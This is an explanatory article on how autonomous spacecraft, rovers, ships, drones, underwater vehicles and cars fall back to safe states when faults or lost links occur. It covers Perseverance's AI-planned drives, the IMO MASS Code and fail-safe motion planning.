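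Operators had little chance to intervene. During a 13-minute contact on 2 November, the spacecraft reported numerous alarms but no immediate danger. At the next contact, two hours later, the main receivers detected no signal, because the corrupted setting had pointed the antenna away from Earth. The team declared an emergency on 4 November, by which time the batteries had probably been empty for more than a day. NASA ended its recovery efforts in January 2007.

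The holding time was therefore about half a day, far below JPL's target of two weeks. The response also broke JPL's rule about false alarms, because it was much more dangerous than the original problem, a panel resting against its stop. JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss* adds that the programmed response did not check whether the new orientation was thermally safe. The review board recommended checking other missions' contingency modes for overheating and reviewing unusual changes to stored data more thoroughly before sending them.

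A fallback state often depends on settings that the system never uses in normal operation, so an error in one of them stays hidden until an emergency. Operators could have found this one by reading back and checking the memory, or by simulating contingency mode with the values actually on board.

NASA records two cases in which safe mode failed or could have failed. An investigation found that a flawed safe mode in the attitude control system directly caused the loss of the Lewis satellite. Its operators had relied on that mode without proof that it worked and had not monitored the spacecraft adequately. Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter kept identical copies of its file system in case one memory unit broke, but engineers discovered after launch that radiation from a solar flare could corrupt all the copies at once. The spacecraft might have needed those files to enter safe mode while it was dipping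 into the Martian atmosphere to slow down.

### Rovers that stop and wait

A rover is more like the shuttle than like an orbiter, because it can stop. It also has no traffic around it, so a halt on firm ground usually causes only a delay. Operators send a plan, the rover carries it out, and they learn the result later. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that human planners normally mark a route with waypoints no more than about 100 metres apart.

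Perseverance can respond to obstacles between waypoints in several ways. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the 42.3 kilometres the rover had driven by 11 December 2025.

| Mode | Response to an obstacle | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Steers around it | 75.3% |
| Guarded | Stops | 0.6% |
| Unguarded | Follows the path sent from Earth | 23.4% |

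Perseverance's guarded mode is a pure halt rule: the rover stops at an obstacle and waits for a new plan from Earth. It had driven only 257 metres in this mode in almost five years because each stop delays the drive. If it met an obstacle every 40 metres and received one new plan a day, a 400-metre drive would take ten days. On 19 June 2025, it drove 411.7 metres in one Martian day, 403 of them in the mode that steers around obstacles.

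Planners can still limit where the rover goes in that mode by marking keep-out zones on its map before a drive. Maimone and colleagues state that over 90% of all driving has been autonomous. Their breakdown supports a figure of about 75% for driving in which the rover chooses its way around obstacles, so the higher figure presumably uses a broader definition of autonomy.

The extra autonomy has not made the rover slower. It averaged 93 metres an hour when avoiding obstacles and 82 when following a path from Earth, although the two modes may have covered different kinds of ground. NASA (2026) announced that on 11 October 2026 Perseverance set the record for distance driven on another world. Gough (2026), in *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*, gives the total as 45.22 kilometres and credits AutoNav, the rover's autonomous driving system.

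Perseverance still halts when it cannot confirm that it is making progress. It measures its movement by tracking features in successive camera images, a method called visual odometry, and compares the result with how far its wheels have turned. A large difference means the wheels are slipping. A rover that keeps driving while its wheels slip can get stuck, as Spirit did when it drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. In 2024, as Perseverance began to climb the rim of Jezero Crater, loose ground ended many of its drives even after operators raised the slip limit. They eventually got it up the slope by driving it backwards and sideways towards firmer ground.

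Later in the climb, the rover reached ground so featureless that visual odometry often failed. One 75-metre stretch accounted for 34 failures, or 42% of the mission's total up to December 2025. The first two drives there ended in a fault, and each time the rover stopped and waited.

For the third drive, on 3 December 2024, planners disabled the usual protection and required visual odometry to succeed only once every 20 metres. They thought this was safe because the rover is designed to free itself even if its wheels turn for 20 metres without moving it forward, and because the ground there had proved firm. After 26 metres the terrain became more varied and visual odometry worked normally again.

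Ground with similarly few visual features probably caused the helicopter Ingenuity to crash, as it had only seconds to react. Perseverance could stand still while people examined the pictures, looked up the mechanical limits and wrote a rule for that one slope. The halt rule gave them time to find out that relaxing it was safe before they did so.

Uncertainty about position also limits how far the rover can go alone, since a keep-out zone helps little if the rover does not know where it is. In February 2026, Perseverance found its position for the first time by matching its pictures to a map made from orbit. The calculation ran on a commercial processor with known memory faults, so the software repeated it and accepted an answer only when two results agreed to within about 10 centimetres. The first attempt failed, and the next two agreed. Maimone and colleagues expect this to allow drives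 of a kilometre or more from a single plan.

### Drives planned by a language model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed routes written by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. JPL calls these the first AI-planned drives on another world.

The model, Claude, ran on Earth. It used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and laid out a continuous path. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL's engineers first gave Claude information from their years of driving the rover. Claude then built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

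Before upload, engineers ran the plan's commands on a virtual copy of the rover and verified more than 500,000 variables, including its predicted positions. They also reviewed the route and made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, ground-level pictures showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital images did. Claude had not seen those pictures, and the rover's drivers divided the route there into shorter segments. JPL's description of a route made "without the input of human route planners" therefore applies only to the first version of the route.

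According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that this method could halve the time they spend planning routes. Two successful drives show that it can work, but they are too few to measure how often a plan might contain an error that both the simulation and the reviewers miss. The language model does not have to be right every time, because it finished its work before the rover moved, when people on Earth could still correct an error, and Perseverance continued to compare possible paths with the ground in front of it during the drive.

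## What do ships, drones and underwater vehicles do when they lose contact?

Most ships, drones and underwater vehicles cannot wait for help as easily as a rover on firm ground. A ship without propulsion drifts, a drone drains its battery even while hovering, and ice may block an underwater vehicle from surfacing. Designers have to choose a fallback state in advance because the operator may be unable to change the plan once contact fails.

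### An envelope that includes the operator

Most designers of autonomous ships expect people and software to share control, but an operational design domain describes only what the automation can handle. *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) therefore extends it to an operational envelope. The envelope covers conditions around the ship and the state of its equipment, and it assigns every task in each condition to the automation, a human or both. For example, the automation might navigate in light traffic and an operator on shore in dense traffic. If the ship leaves the envelope, it enters one of a set of fallback states.

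Two times determine whether an operator may leave the controls. The maximum response time, *T*<sub>MR</sub>, is the longest the operator may need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The response deadline, *T*<sub>DL</sub>, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe by itself. The operator may leave only if

*T*<sub>DL</sub> > *T*<sub>MR</sub>

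Rødseth and colleagues suggest rough values for *T*<sub>MR</sub> of 20 minutes for a crew that is asleep and one minute for a crew that is awake but busy with something else.

Suppose two ships approach head-on at 15 knots each, and the automation on one detects the other at 12 nautical miles. They will meet in 24 minutes. If the ship must start turning when they are 3 miles apart, the deadline is 18 minutes, which is long enough for a crew that is awake but not for one that is asleep. The ship's overall deadline is the shortest deadline of any of its functions, so an engine fault that the automation can manage for only five minutes would reduce it to five minutes.

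If the deadline expires before anyone takes control, the ship enters a fallback state and the holding time begins. A ship that has plenty of time to call for help can still have very little holding time once it has stopped.

Rødseth and colleagues give several reasons for keeping people involved. A ship is expensive enough to justify a staffed control centre, and it usually moves slowly and has room to manoeuvre, so an operator has time to understand the situation. Software also cannot determine what the person steering another ship will do. In *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, Fjørtoft and Rødseth (2020) add that the automation is simpler to design if a human handles the hardest situations. They think this may make autonomous ships more likely than autonomous cars, at least in mixed traffic.

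If the human is on shore, that advantage depends on the link. If the envelope assigns dense traffic to a remote operator and the link fails in dense traffic, nobody is left to navigate. A remotely driven car has the same problem when its connection degrades halfway through a construction site.

### The MASS Code

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted the first global safety code for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS). The code is voluntary and took effect on 1 July. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). IMO plans to adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). In *IMO MSC 111* (2026), the ship classification society DNV describes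 2032 as the earliest date and notes that the timetable may need to change.

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) uses "operational design domain" for a single system or function and "operational envelope" for the ship as a whole. Having both terms makes it possible to distinguish a local problem from a ship-wide one.

| Situation | Term in the Code | What should happen |
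|---|---|---|
| One system is outside its domain, but the ship is inside its envelope | Degraded state | The ship may continue |
| The ship cannot stay inside its envelope | Fallback state | The ship follows a predefined response |
| The ship is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state | Unsafe state | The system alerts the operators |
| The ship deviates beyond its fallback state | No separate term | The operators activate a contingency plan |

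If fog makes the cameras unusable, they have left their domain, but the ship can carry on if its envelope allows it to navigate by radar. If the radar then fails too, the ship may have to enter a fallback state. A rule that stopped the ship whenever one system left its domain would cause many unnecessary halts.

The Code also covers what happens after a ship enters its fallback state, which the rules for driverless cars mostly leave out. The planned response has to include staying in that state safely and recovering from it. Designers should assess the risk of each fallback state, and being in one "should not result in an intolerable risk". Depending on the assessment, a ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time.

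IMO does not prescribe the state, so one ship might anchor, another might hold its position with its engines, and a third might move slowly away from traffic. The company seeking approval proposes the state, and the maritime authority of the country where the ship is registered decides whether to accept it. As with the UN rules for cars, safety therefore depends heavily on how critically that authority examines the proposal.

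Under the Code, the ship's data link should keep its capacity after any single failure. The link has to be monitored, and the ship should enter a fallback state when necessary. If a security incident cuts communications, the ship should be able to remain in that state until it has a secure connection again, and the Code sets no limit on how long that may take. JPL's spacecraft, by contrast, have a target of two weeks, which engineers can design for and test.

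If an intruder compromises the control centre, the ship must also stop accepting its commands. The Code calls for a separate way to disconnect the centre safely. The ship then stays in a fallback state, or someone takes control from a secure location, which may be on board.

A human master remains responsible for the ship at all times and should have the means to intervene, even from shore. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, examined an advanced draft of the code and argued that requiring human oversight seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship, whose functions work without human intervention. The adopted text keeps both the requirement and the definition. They are compatible in ordinary operation because a master can supervise functions that run by themselves. When the link fails, a master on shore is still responsible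 but cannot intervene, and the ship's safety depends on a plan approved months or years earlier.

Lloyd's Register, another classification society, has proposed a refined operational envelope to remove ambiguities, including about how a ship moves between states. For the minutes before a human takes over, Christensen (2025) proposes using vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, to make sense of scenes unlike those the ship's software was trained on. Meanwhile, the ship carries out a short fallback manoeuvre that a human can override. This could help while someone is on the way to the controls, but it doesn't cover an outage that lasts all night.

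### Why a stopped ship is not at rest

Unlike a car with its brakes on, a ship that stops its engine drifts with the wind and current. It soon loses its steering too, because a rudder works only when water flows past it. Rødseth and colleagues use this case as their example of why a fully safe fallback may be impossible to define.

The holding time depends mainly on what the vessel would drift into. A ship that drifts at 1 knot, about half a metre a second, towards shallow water 250 metres away will run aground in about eight minutes. Fifty nautical miles from the coast, the same ship would have about two days. The same instruction to stop and wait can therefore be reasonable on one leg of a voyage and dangerous on the next. NTSB's *Software Flaw Led to Grounding of New York Passenger Ferry* makes the similar point that a crew that loses propulsion and steering in a channel or near other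 hazards has to act quickly.

An anchor can hold a ship without using its engines, and IMO wants anchoring equipment that software or a remote operator can activate in a fallback state. But an anchor needs water shallow enough for its chain and a seabed that will hold it, and a ship anchored in a narrow channel may block other ships. Holding position with engines and thrusters avoids these problems, but only while the fuel, machinery and position sensors last, so this fallback depends on fail-operational equipment.

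Other vessels also have to avoid the stopped ship. The international collision regulations count a drifting ship as under way, because it is not anchored, aground or tied to the shore. A ship that cannot manoeuvre must show special signals, which at night are two red lights, one above the other. The signals protect it only if someone on the approaching vessel sees them and reacts.

In July 2025, a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit its starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn (2025). The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the first boat as adrift and the second as approaching at high speed. The software fault left the first boat unable to move out of the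 way, and being stopped did not protect it. The MASS Code would not have applied, because it excludes naval vessels.

Small craft are also hard to see. *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*, from the confidential incident-reporting programme CHIRP, describes how a crew transfer vessel heading into the sun's reflection hit and sank a low-lying uncrewed boat near a wind farm. The uncrewed boat was operating at the time, but a stopped boat would have been just as hard to see and less able to get away.

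Even a ship's own equipment can endanger it after it stops. In April 2020, the dredger Shearwater was towing an unmanned barge near Kinlochbervie, Scotland, when the towline fouled its propeller shafts. *Immobilisation and flooding of dredger Shearwater* (2021), by the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), records that the barge then hit the dredger repeatedly and holed it. It took a lifeboat, a workboat and an emergency towing vessel to bring the situation under control. A ship with nobody on board would depend even more on help arriving in time.

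Operators can also deliberately send a vessel outside its limits. In another case, CHIRP found that a company had extended an uncrewed vessel's mission for commercial reasons despite known weather risks, which the operations team understood but the commercial team did not. An onboard monitor could not have corrected that decision before the weather arrived.

### What a drone does without its link

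A drone's lost-link procedure usually uses some combination of four actions. The drone may loiter, by hovering or circling, in case the link returns. It may fly back to its launch point, often after climbing to a preset height to clear obstacles. It may land where it is, or end the flight by stopping its motors and sometimes releasing a parachute.

A drone that has lost contact can loiter only if it has spare energy, and can return only if it knows its position and has a clear path. It can land only if the ground below is suitable. Ending the flight is acceptable only if the drone is unlikely to hit anyone.

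Energy often runs out first, and wind can make the margin much smaller than it appears on a map. Suppose a drone flies at 15 metres a second through the air and travels 5 kilometres with a 10-metre-a-second tailwind. The outward trip takes 3 minutes and 20 seconds, but the return against the wind takes almost 17 minutes. If the battery lasts 25 minutes, the drone can wait at the far end for the link to return for at most five minutes, and waiting that long would leave it with nothing in reserve when it got back.

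A crash in the North Sea shows that a drone can start an automatic return without completing it. On 17 April 2017, a pilot on a ship was flying an inspection drone. About 30 metres from the ship, the drone appeared to enter its "Come Home High" mode, which indicated a lost link. AAIB (2017), the UK's air accident investigators, reported that the pilot tried two other control modes, but the drone remained uncontrollable and descended into the sea. The manufacturer tested the software, the aircraft and the ground station and found no fault. The cause therefore remains unknown, and the link may not have failed.

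A lost-contact procedure can itself create danger. In September 2016, an uncrewed helicopter lost its data link while flying at Lighthouse Beach in Ballina, Australia. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the navigation system contained the wrong home position, and that the helicopter set off towards that position when the link failed. Its operators never recovered it. The return function worked as designed, but it took the helicopter away from the people who could have landed it. The error had no effect until the fallback began, as with the corrupted antenna setting on Mars Global Surveyor.

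A Predator B drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006 after its crew deliberately triggered its lost-link procedure. The pilot's console had frozen, and when the pilot moved to a second console, a lever there was set to cut off the fuel. The crew did not know why the drone was losing height, so they switched off the ground transmitter. The procedure, written for an aircraft that had lost only its link, required the drone to climb and fly to a holding area, but it had no engine power and glided into the ground. Nobody was hurt.

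### Room for a drone to go wrong

Aviation authorities in Europe and elsewhere use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by an international group of regulators called JARUS, to decide whether a drone flight is safe enough. It places two margins around the planned flight.

The drone normally stays in the flight geography, the space that contains its planned route. The flight geography is surrounded by the contingency volume, where the operator or the drone uses abnormal procedures, such as returning home, to regain normal flight. Together they form the operational volume. If the drone leaves the operational volume, the operator has lost control of the operation and uses emergency procedures, which may include ending the flight. On the ground, the area beneath the operational volume is surrounded by a ground-risk buffer, where the drone can come down without reaching people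 beyond it.

Suppose a drone is flying at 20 metres a second when it crosses the edge of its flight geography. If the system needs one second to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the drone travels 20 metres before braking and 50 metres while braking, so the contingency volume has to be at least 70 metres wide, plus an allowance for wind and position errors.

A simple starting rule makes the ground-risk buffer as wide as the drone is high. For a drone at 120 metres, that is 120 metres. Ignoring air resistance, an object falling from this height takes

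√(2 × 120 / 9.81) ≈ 4.9 seconds

to reach the ground. At 20 metres a second it would travel about 99 metres sideways, so the buffer would be wide enough. A parachute changes the result. If the drone descends at 5 metres a second in a wind of 8 metres a second, it stays in the air for 24 seconds and drifts 192 metres. The parachute softens the impact but takes the drone beyond the buffer, so the operator needs a wider one.

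The ground-risk buffer does not protect other aircraft. A drone returning home may cross the path of a helicopter whose pilot doesn't know about the lost link. Larger drones can transmit transponder code 7400 to alert air traffic controllers to the lost link, so that they can keep other aircraft away. This works best if the controllers already know which route the drone will follow.

Since 2016, the US rules for small drones, known as Part 107, have required the pilot or an observer to keep the aircraft in sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed separate rules, Part 108, that would replace many individual waivers with permits and certificates for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. Staff would supervise largely automated aircraft rather than fly them by hand, so the programmed response to a lost link would matter more.

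The FAA has also written airworthiness criteria for particular delivery drones that require the aircraft to carry out a predetermined action automatically and immediately when the control link fails. The manufacturer chooses the action and describes it in the flight manual. This makes the drone predictable, but a predictable route home is safe only if someone has checked the home position, the obstacles and the energy needed. Rules for armed systems that lose contact must also address what an aircraft may do without human approval.

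### Underwater vehicles are usually out of contact

Underwater vehicles often lose contact during normal operation. Acoustic links are slow and carry little data, and layers of water at different temperatures can bend the sound away from the receiver. Many vehicles therefore follow a plan on their own for hours and report when they surface. A rule that aborted the mission whenever the signal was lost would end most missions almost immediately.

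The software instead aborts for problems such as a leak, a low battery, excessive depth or a mission that has lasted too long. The vehicle usually aborts by dropping a weight and floating to the surface. Designers often hold the weight with an electromagnet, so that a power failure releases it too. At the surface, the vehicle can find its position by satellite and transmit it to the ship.

This fallback needs almost no energy, because buoyancy lifts the vehicle, but it is slow. At 1 metre a second, a vehicle 3,000 metres down takes 50 minutes to surface, and a current of 0.2 metres a second will move it 600 metres in that time. It then drifts until the ship arrives, and is as hard to see from passing vessels as the boat that sank near the wind farm. These risks are usually acceptable in open water with little traffic.

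Under an ice shelf, floating to the surface can cause the loss it is meant to prevent. The vehicle rises until it is trapped against the ice, without a satellite signal or radio link. The ice may be hundreds of metres thick, and a ship can get no closer than the edge of the shelf. A false alarm that puts a spacecraft into safe mode interrupts its work for a few days, but under the ice a false alarm can lead to the loss of the vehicle.

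Designers can program the vehicle to turn round and leave instead. That requires working motors, enough energy and an accurate estimate of its position. At 1.5 metres a second, a vehicle 17 kilometres inside an ice cavity needs more than three hours to get out. If the fault is in its battery or navigation system, neither floating up nor turning back is safe.

### Autosub2 and Ran

British scientists lost the underwater vehicle Autosub2 beneath Antarctica's Fimbul Ice Shelf on 16 February 2005, after it had completed one mission there. A board of inquiry could not establish exactly what had happened, partly because nobody could recover the vehicle or its data. The board thought a technical fault was likely, possibly one introduced during manufacture or assembly. If a fault had stopped the vehicle in open water, the scientists might only have had to find it on the surface and repair it.

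The University of Gothenburg lost its vehicle Ran beneath another Antarctic ice shelf, Dotson, in January 2024. Two years earlier, Ran had spent 27 days mapping the underside of the shelf, travelling more than 1,000 kilometres and reaching 17 kilometres into the cavity. In 2024 it completed one dive under the shelf but did not return from the next. Searches found no trace of it, and its operators do not know whether it hit the ice, lost power or became trapped. Its successful dives in 2022 showed that it could work under ice, but they could not rule out a rare fault or unfamiliar terrain.

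The MASS Code covers cargo ships on the surface, so it does not apply to research vehicles like these. Their owners largely decide for themselves how much risk of loss to accept.

### Estimating the risk under ice

Owners run too few missions under ice to directly measure the risk of losing a vehicle. Six missions without a loss are compatible with a 39% chance of loss per mission, because a vehicle with that risk would survive all six about 5% of the time.

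Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010), in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, also used past faults to assess the risk of planned missions by Autosub3, the successor to Autosub2, under Antarctica's Pine Island Glacier. Eight experts reviewed 63 faults and incidents from the vehicle's history and estimated how likely each would have been to cause its loss. A fault that is a minor nuisance in open water can be judged much more likely to cause a loss under an ice shelf.

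The researchers combined these judgements with the distance at which each fault occurred. In simplified form, the estimated chance that the vehicle survives to distance *x* is

*S*(*x*) = ∏ (1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub> / *n*<sub>*i*</sub>)

The product includes every fault that occurred before distance *x*. Here *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability that fault *i* would cause a loss, and *n*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of past missions that reached at least the distance where fault *i* occurred.

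Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 missions reached 30 kilometres and one developed a fault there. If the experts give that fault a 40% chance of causing a loss under an ice shelf, it lowers the estimated chance of survival by 2%. If they give it a 5% chance in open water, the reduction is 0.25%. The fault and the vehicle are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the fallback.

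An operator can use the resulting curve to decide how far a vehicle should travel in open water before it goes under the ice. If many faults appear in the first 10 kilometres, a test run of that length will expose some of them while the ship can still recover the vehicle. But the estimate depends on the experts, who may disagree widely about faults that have never caused a loss. It also assumes past faults represent future ones, which may not be true after engineers repair or modify the vehicle.

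Autosub3 then completed six missions under Pine Island Glacier in 2009, covering about 500 kilometres. This is encouraging, but six successes cannot confirm that a risk estimate was accurate, as the earlier calculation shows.

### Energy, position and other traffic

The same three conditions determine how long each of these fallback states lasts.

| Fallback state | Energy | Position | Other traffic |
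|---|---|---|---|
| Ship at anchor | Little needed to stay in place | Needs suitable depth and seabed | May block a channel |
| Ship holding position under power | Limited by fuel and working machinery | Needs reliable position sensors | Others must see and avoid it |
| Drone returning home | Limited by battery and wind | Needs the correct home position and a clear path | May cross the path of crewed aircraft |
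| Underwater vehicle on the surface | Buoyancy keeps it afloat | Needs open water above | Hard for ships to see |

Operators can often calculate energy needs before departure, and can turn back or land early to preserve a reserve. Position is harder to manage because the same action has different effects in different places. Dropping an anchor may stop a ship in a bay but not in deep water, and dropping a weight may save an underwater vehicle in the open sea but trap it under ice. Planners therefore need a fallback for each part of a route. Where they cannot find one, they can exclude that part, add an escort such as a tug, or explicitly accept the risk of losing the craft. Accepting that risk is much easier to defend for an empty research vehicle than for a cargo ship in a busy harbour.

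## Can engineers guarantee that a safe fallback always exists?

Even if the operational design domain excludes places with no good fallback, such as an ice shelf or a bridge with no shoulder, a vehicle on an approved road can still get into a position that has none. For example, a car driving too fast to stop before a stationary lorry has lost its fallback even though every part of it works. Several engineering methods try to prevent this by requiring that, at every moment, the system has a manoeuvre that uses only onboard equipment and ends in an acceptable fallback state.

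### The condition for a car

If a car's fallback is to brake in its lane, the condition limits its speed. Let *v* be the speed, *t* the delay between a problem and the start of braking, *a* the deceleration and *d* the distance ahead that the car knows to be clear. The car travels *vt* before the brakes act and *v*²/(2*a*) while it slows down, so it needs

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*

at all times. The table gives the highest speed that satisfies this when 40 metres are clear.

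| Deceleration | Delay of 0.5 s | Delay of 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 11.7 m/s (42 km/h) | 10.0 m/s (36 km/h) |
| 4 m/s² | 16.0 m/s (58 km/h) | 12.9 m/s (46 km/h) |
| 8 m/s² | 21.6 m/s (78 km/h) | 16.0 m/s (58 km/h) |

Suppose the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared and its delay grows from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, but it keeps driving at 16 metres per second. It now needs 56 metres to stop, and would hit an obstacle 40 metres ahead at about 41 km/h.

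For a remotely driven car, the delay includes the time it takes to detect a lost link, because software can't immediately distinguish one from a late message. If the software waits one second for a message and the brakes need another half second, the delay is 1.5 seconds, and the car has to drive more slowly even while the link is working. A shorter wait would permit a higher speed but cause more needless stops.

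Planning to brake harder also permits a higher speed, but it raises the risk of being hit from behind. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes a similar trade-off between comfort and caution. A planner that reserves room for gentle braking has to look further ahead, where more could go wrong, so it will more often drive too cautiously. The researchers chose a braking rate of 4 metres per second squared as a compromise. The clear distance *d* also shrinks when a parked van blocks the view, so the car has to slow down before any hazard appears.

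### When a remote operator leaves the vehicle's own domain

Brettin and colleagues argue that using remote operation to extend an automated vehicle's domain can leave the vehicle with no fallback. Companies often present remote operation this way, with the software driving where it can and a person helping everywhere else.

Their construction-site example leads to a dilemma. If the automated system can handle the site, it hardly needs an operator. If it can't, losing the link to the operator leaves the vehicle with only the software that needed help.

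The same can happen partway through a trip that began well. If rain starts while an operator is guiding the vehicle, the software may become unable to perform its minimal-risk manoeuvre. The operator can still see and steer, so nothing appears to be wrong until the link fails.

Their remedy is to limit teleoperation to conditions in which the vehicle can reach an adequate minimal-risk condition by itself. This amounts to a separate operational design domain for remote driving and remote assistance. It can be larger than the automated system's own domain because the dedicated system that brings the vehicle to a minimal-risk condition has no other task.

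In their example, the automated system and the teleoperation system can both handle a highway with a limit of 80 km/h in dry weather. Only the teleoperation system can handle rain, and neither can handle snow. An authority might permit the vehicle on that highway in summer. The automated system would drive in dry weather and a remote operator would take over in rain, with the dedicated system ready to stop the vehicle if the link failed. In winter, the authority might refuse permission because snow is too likely.

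Other researchers have limited remote driving by network quality, for example by measuring coverage and planning routes only through areas where it is good. This makes lost links less frequent, but each loss is as dangerous as before. A fleet that drives a million kilometres a year and loses its link once every 10,000 kilometres still loses it 100 times a year. If the vehicle can always stop safely by itself, a lost link only interrupts the service. Developers could then treat the link's reliability as an ordinary quality issue and would not have to give the link an automotive safety integrity level, a formal rating that is hard to assign to a public mobile network. Coverage maps would still help in choosing routes, and a vehicle could slow down when its connection weakened.

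The proposal has a drawback, which Brettin and colleagues acknowledge. The dedicated system must perceive its surroundings and choose a suitable place to stop, with no human to take over if it fails. That makes it a Level 4 system, and many developers use remote operation because Level 4 is so hard to build. Stopping at a construction site should be easier than driving through one, since the system does not need to work out where the temporary lane leads. But it still has to recognise workers and traffic in a place that was too difficult for the main software.

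A vehicle can also leave the teleoperation domain without anyone noticing. If the domain requires a signal delay below 250 milliseconds and the actual delay fluctuates around that value, the vehicle may cross the boundary repeatedly. Brettin and colleagues leave this problem to later work, and they have not built or tested the dedicated system.

The shuttle in front of the cones shows how restrictive the proposal could be. An operator could easily steer it around them, but the route uses the oncoming lane, and a stop there might cause a head-on collision. The manoeuvre would be inside the teleoperation domain only if someone held back oncoming traffic, or if the shuttle could reliably leave that lane on its own.

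### Keeping a corridor clear

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich developed the free corridor, which makes the operator partly responsible for preserving the fallback. The operator's screen shows the path the vehicle would follow if the link failed at that moment. The operator has to keep this path free of obstacles, and if the link fails, the vehicle steers along it while braking to a stop.

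Following a stored path requires much less from the vehicle than the dedicated system does, because the vehicle doesn't have to interpret a construction site. The human has already judged the path, and that judgement remains useful for a few seconds after contact ends.

According to Brettin and colleagues' study of lost links, the main difficulty is choosing how long the corridor should be. At 50 km/h with a half-second delay, it must be 55 metres long if the vehicle brakes at 2 m/s², but only 19 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s². On a winding street with parked cars, an operator may be unable to keep 55 metres clear without driving unreasonably slowly. A 19-metre corridor is practical in more places, but it requires almost full braking, which endangers anyone following closely.

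A corridor that is clear now may also be blocked a second later. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van after the link fails, neither the operator nor a vehicle that only follows a stored path can react. A human driver in the same situation can brake harder or swerve.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Runtime assurance applies the condition to any controller that engineers cannot fully verify, such as a large neural network. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. In Simplex, a complex controller does the normal work, a simple controller that engineers have thoroughly checked can keep the system safe, and a switch chooses between them.

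The complex controller can make any number of errors without causing an accident, provided that the switch acts in time. The switch must therefore identify the states from which the simple controller can still recover, and hand over control before the system leaves them.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres a second towards a wall, and its simple controller can brake at 4 metres per second squared after a half-second delay. The car needs 17.5 metres to stop. But if the switch checks only ten times a second, it also has to allow for what the complex controller might do before the next check. If the car accelerated at 2 metres per second squared for that tenth of a second, it would move about 1 metre closer and then need 18.1 metres to stop. The switch therefore has to act when the wall is about 19.1 metres away.

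A related design, the safety filter, changes the complex controller's commands only as much as necessary to keep the system in the recoverable set, whereas a Simplex switch replaces the controller entirely. Both designs depend on accurate information about the system's state. In the example, if the switch gets its distance to the wall only from a neural network, and the network gets that distance wrong, the switch will act at the wrong time.

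### Verifying a way out before every move

On a busy road, the recoverable states change constantly as other vehicles move. *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, by Magdici and Althoff, presents an early solution, a planner that always maintains an emergency manoeuvre that can stop the car without a collision. Pek and Althoff developed the idea further in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* and tried it on a real car.

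An ordinary planner predicts what other road users will most likely do and proposes a comfortable path. A second program then calculates every place that each of them could legally reach. These areas grow large within a few seconds, so a long path will often cross one even when a collision is unlikely. The program finds the last moment on the proposed path at which the car could still avoid every possible collision, by braking or by swerving into another lane. It keeps the path up to that moment and attaches an emergency path, which Pek and Althoff call a fail-safe trajectory. The car may drive a path only if it has been verified together with its emergency path.

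The proof uses induction: it establishes safety at the start and then shows that each safe step leads to another. The car stays at a standstill until the program has verified a combination. The program then tries to verify a new combination in each planning cycle, and the car switches to it if verification succeeds. Otherwise, the car continues with the old one, whose emergency ending is still valid because it already allowed for every legal movement of other road users.

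Pek and Althoff require an emergency path to end in a state in which the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place or a large enough gap behind the vehicle in front. Otherwise, the path could end just before an unavoidable crash.

A BMW avoided every collision in 127 driving experiments. In one of them, the researchers deliberately gave it a planner that chose random speeds and swerved from side to side. When this planner steered the BMW towards a foam car without reacting to it, the BMW followed its emergency path and stopped just in front of the foam car. In other experiments, the BMW swerved onto the shoulder to avoid a simulated car that had cut in and braked, and changed lanes to avoid a foam pedestrian. The planned braking never exceeded 4 metres per second squared, the middle braking value in the table of speeds.

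These scenes were fairly simple, so the researchers also recorded a human driver in Munich's afternoon traffic and calculated afterwards when the program would have intervened. On the drive where it would have intervened most, the program failed to verify the car's motion in 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%).

| Reason for the intervention | Checks | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle in front | 26 | Yes |
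| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the model | 33 | No |
| Numerical failure while calculating a path | 14 | No |
| Parking vehicle outside the mapped area | 7 | No |

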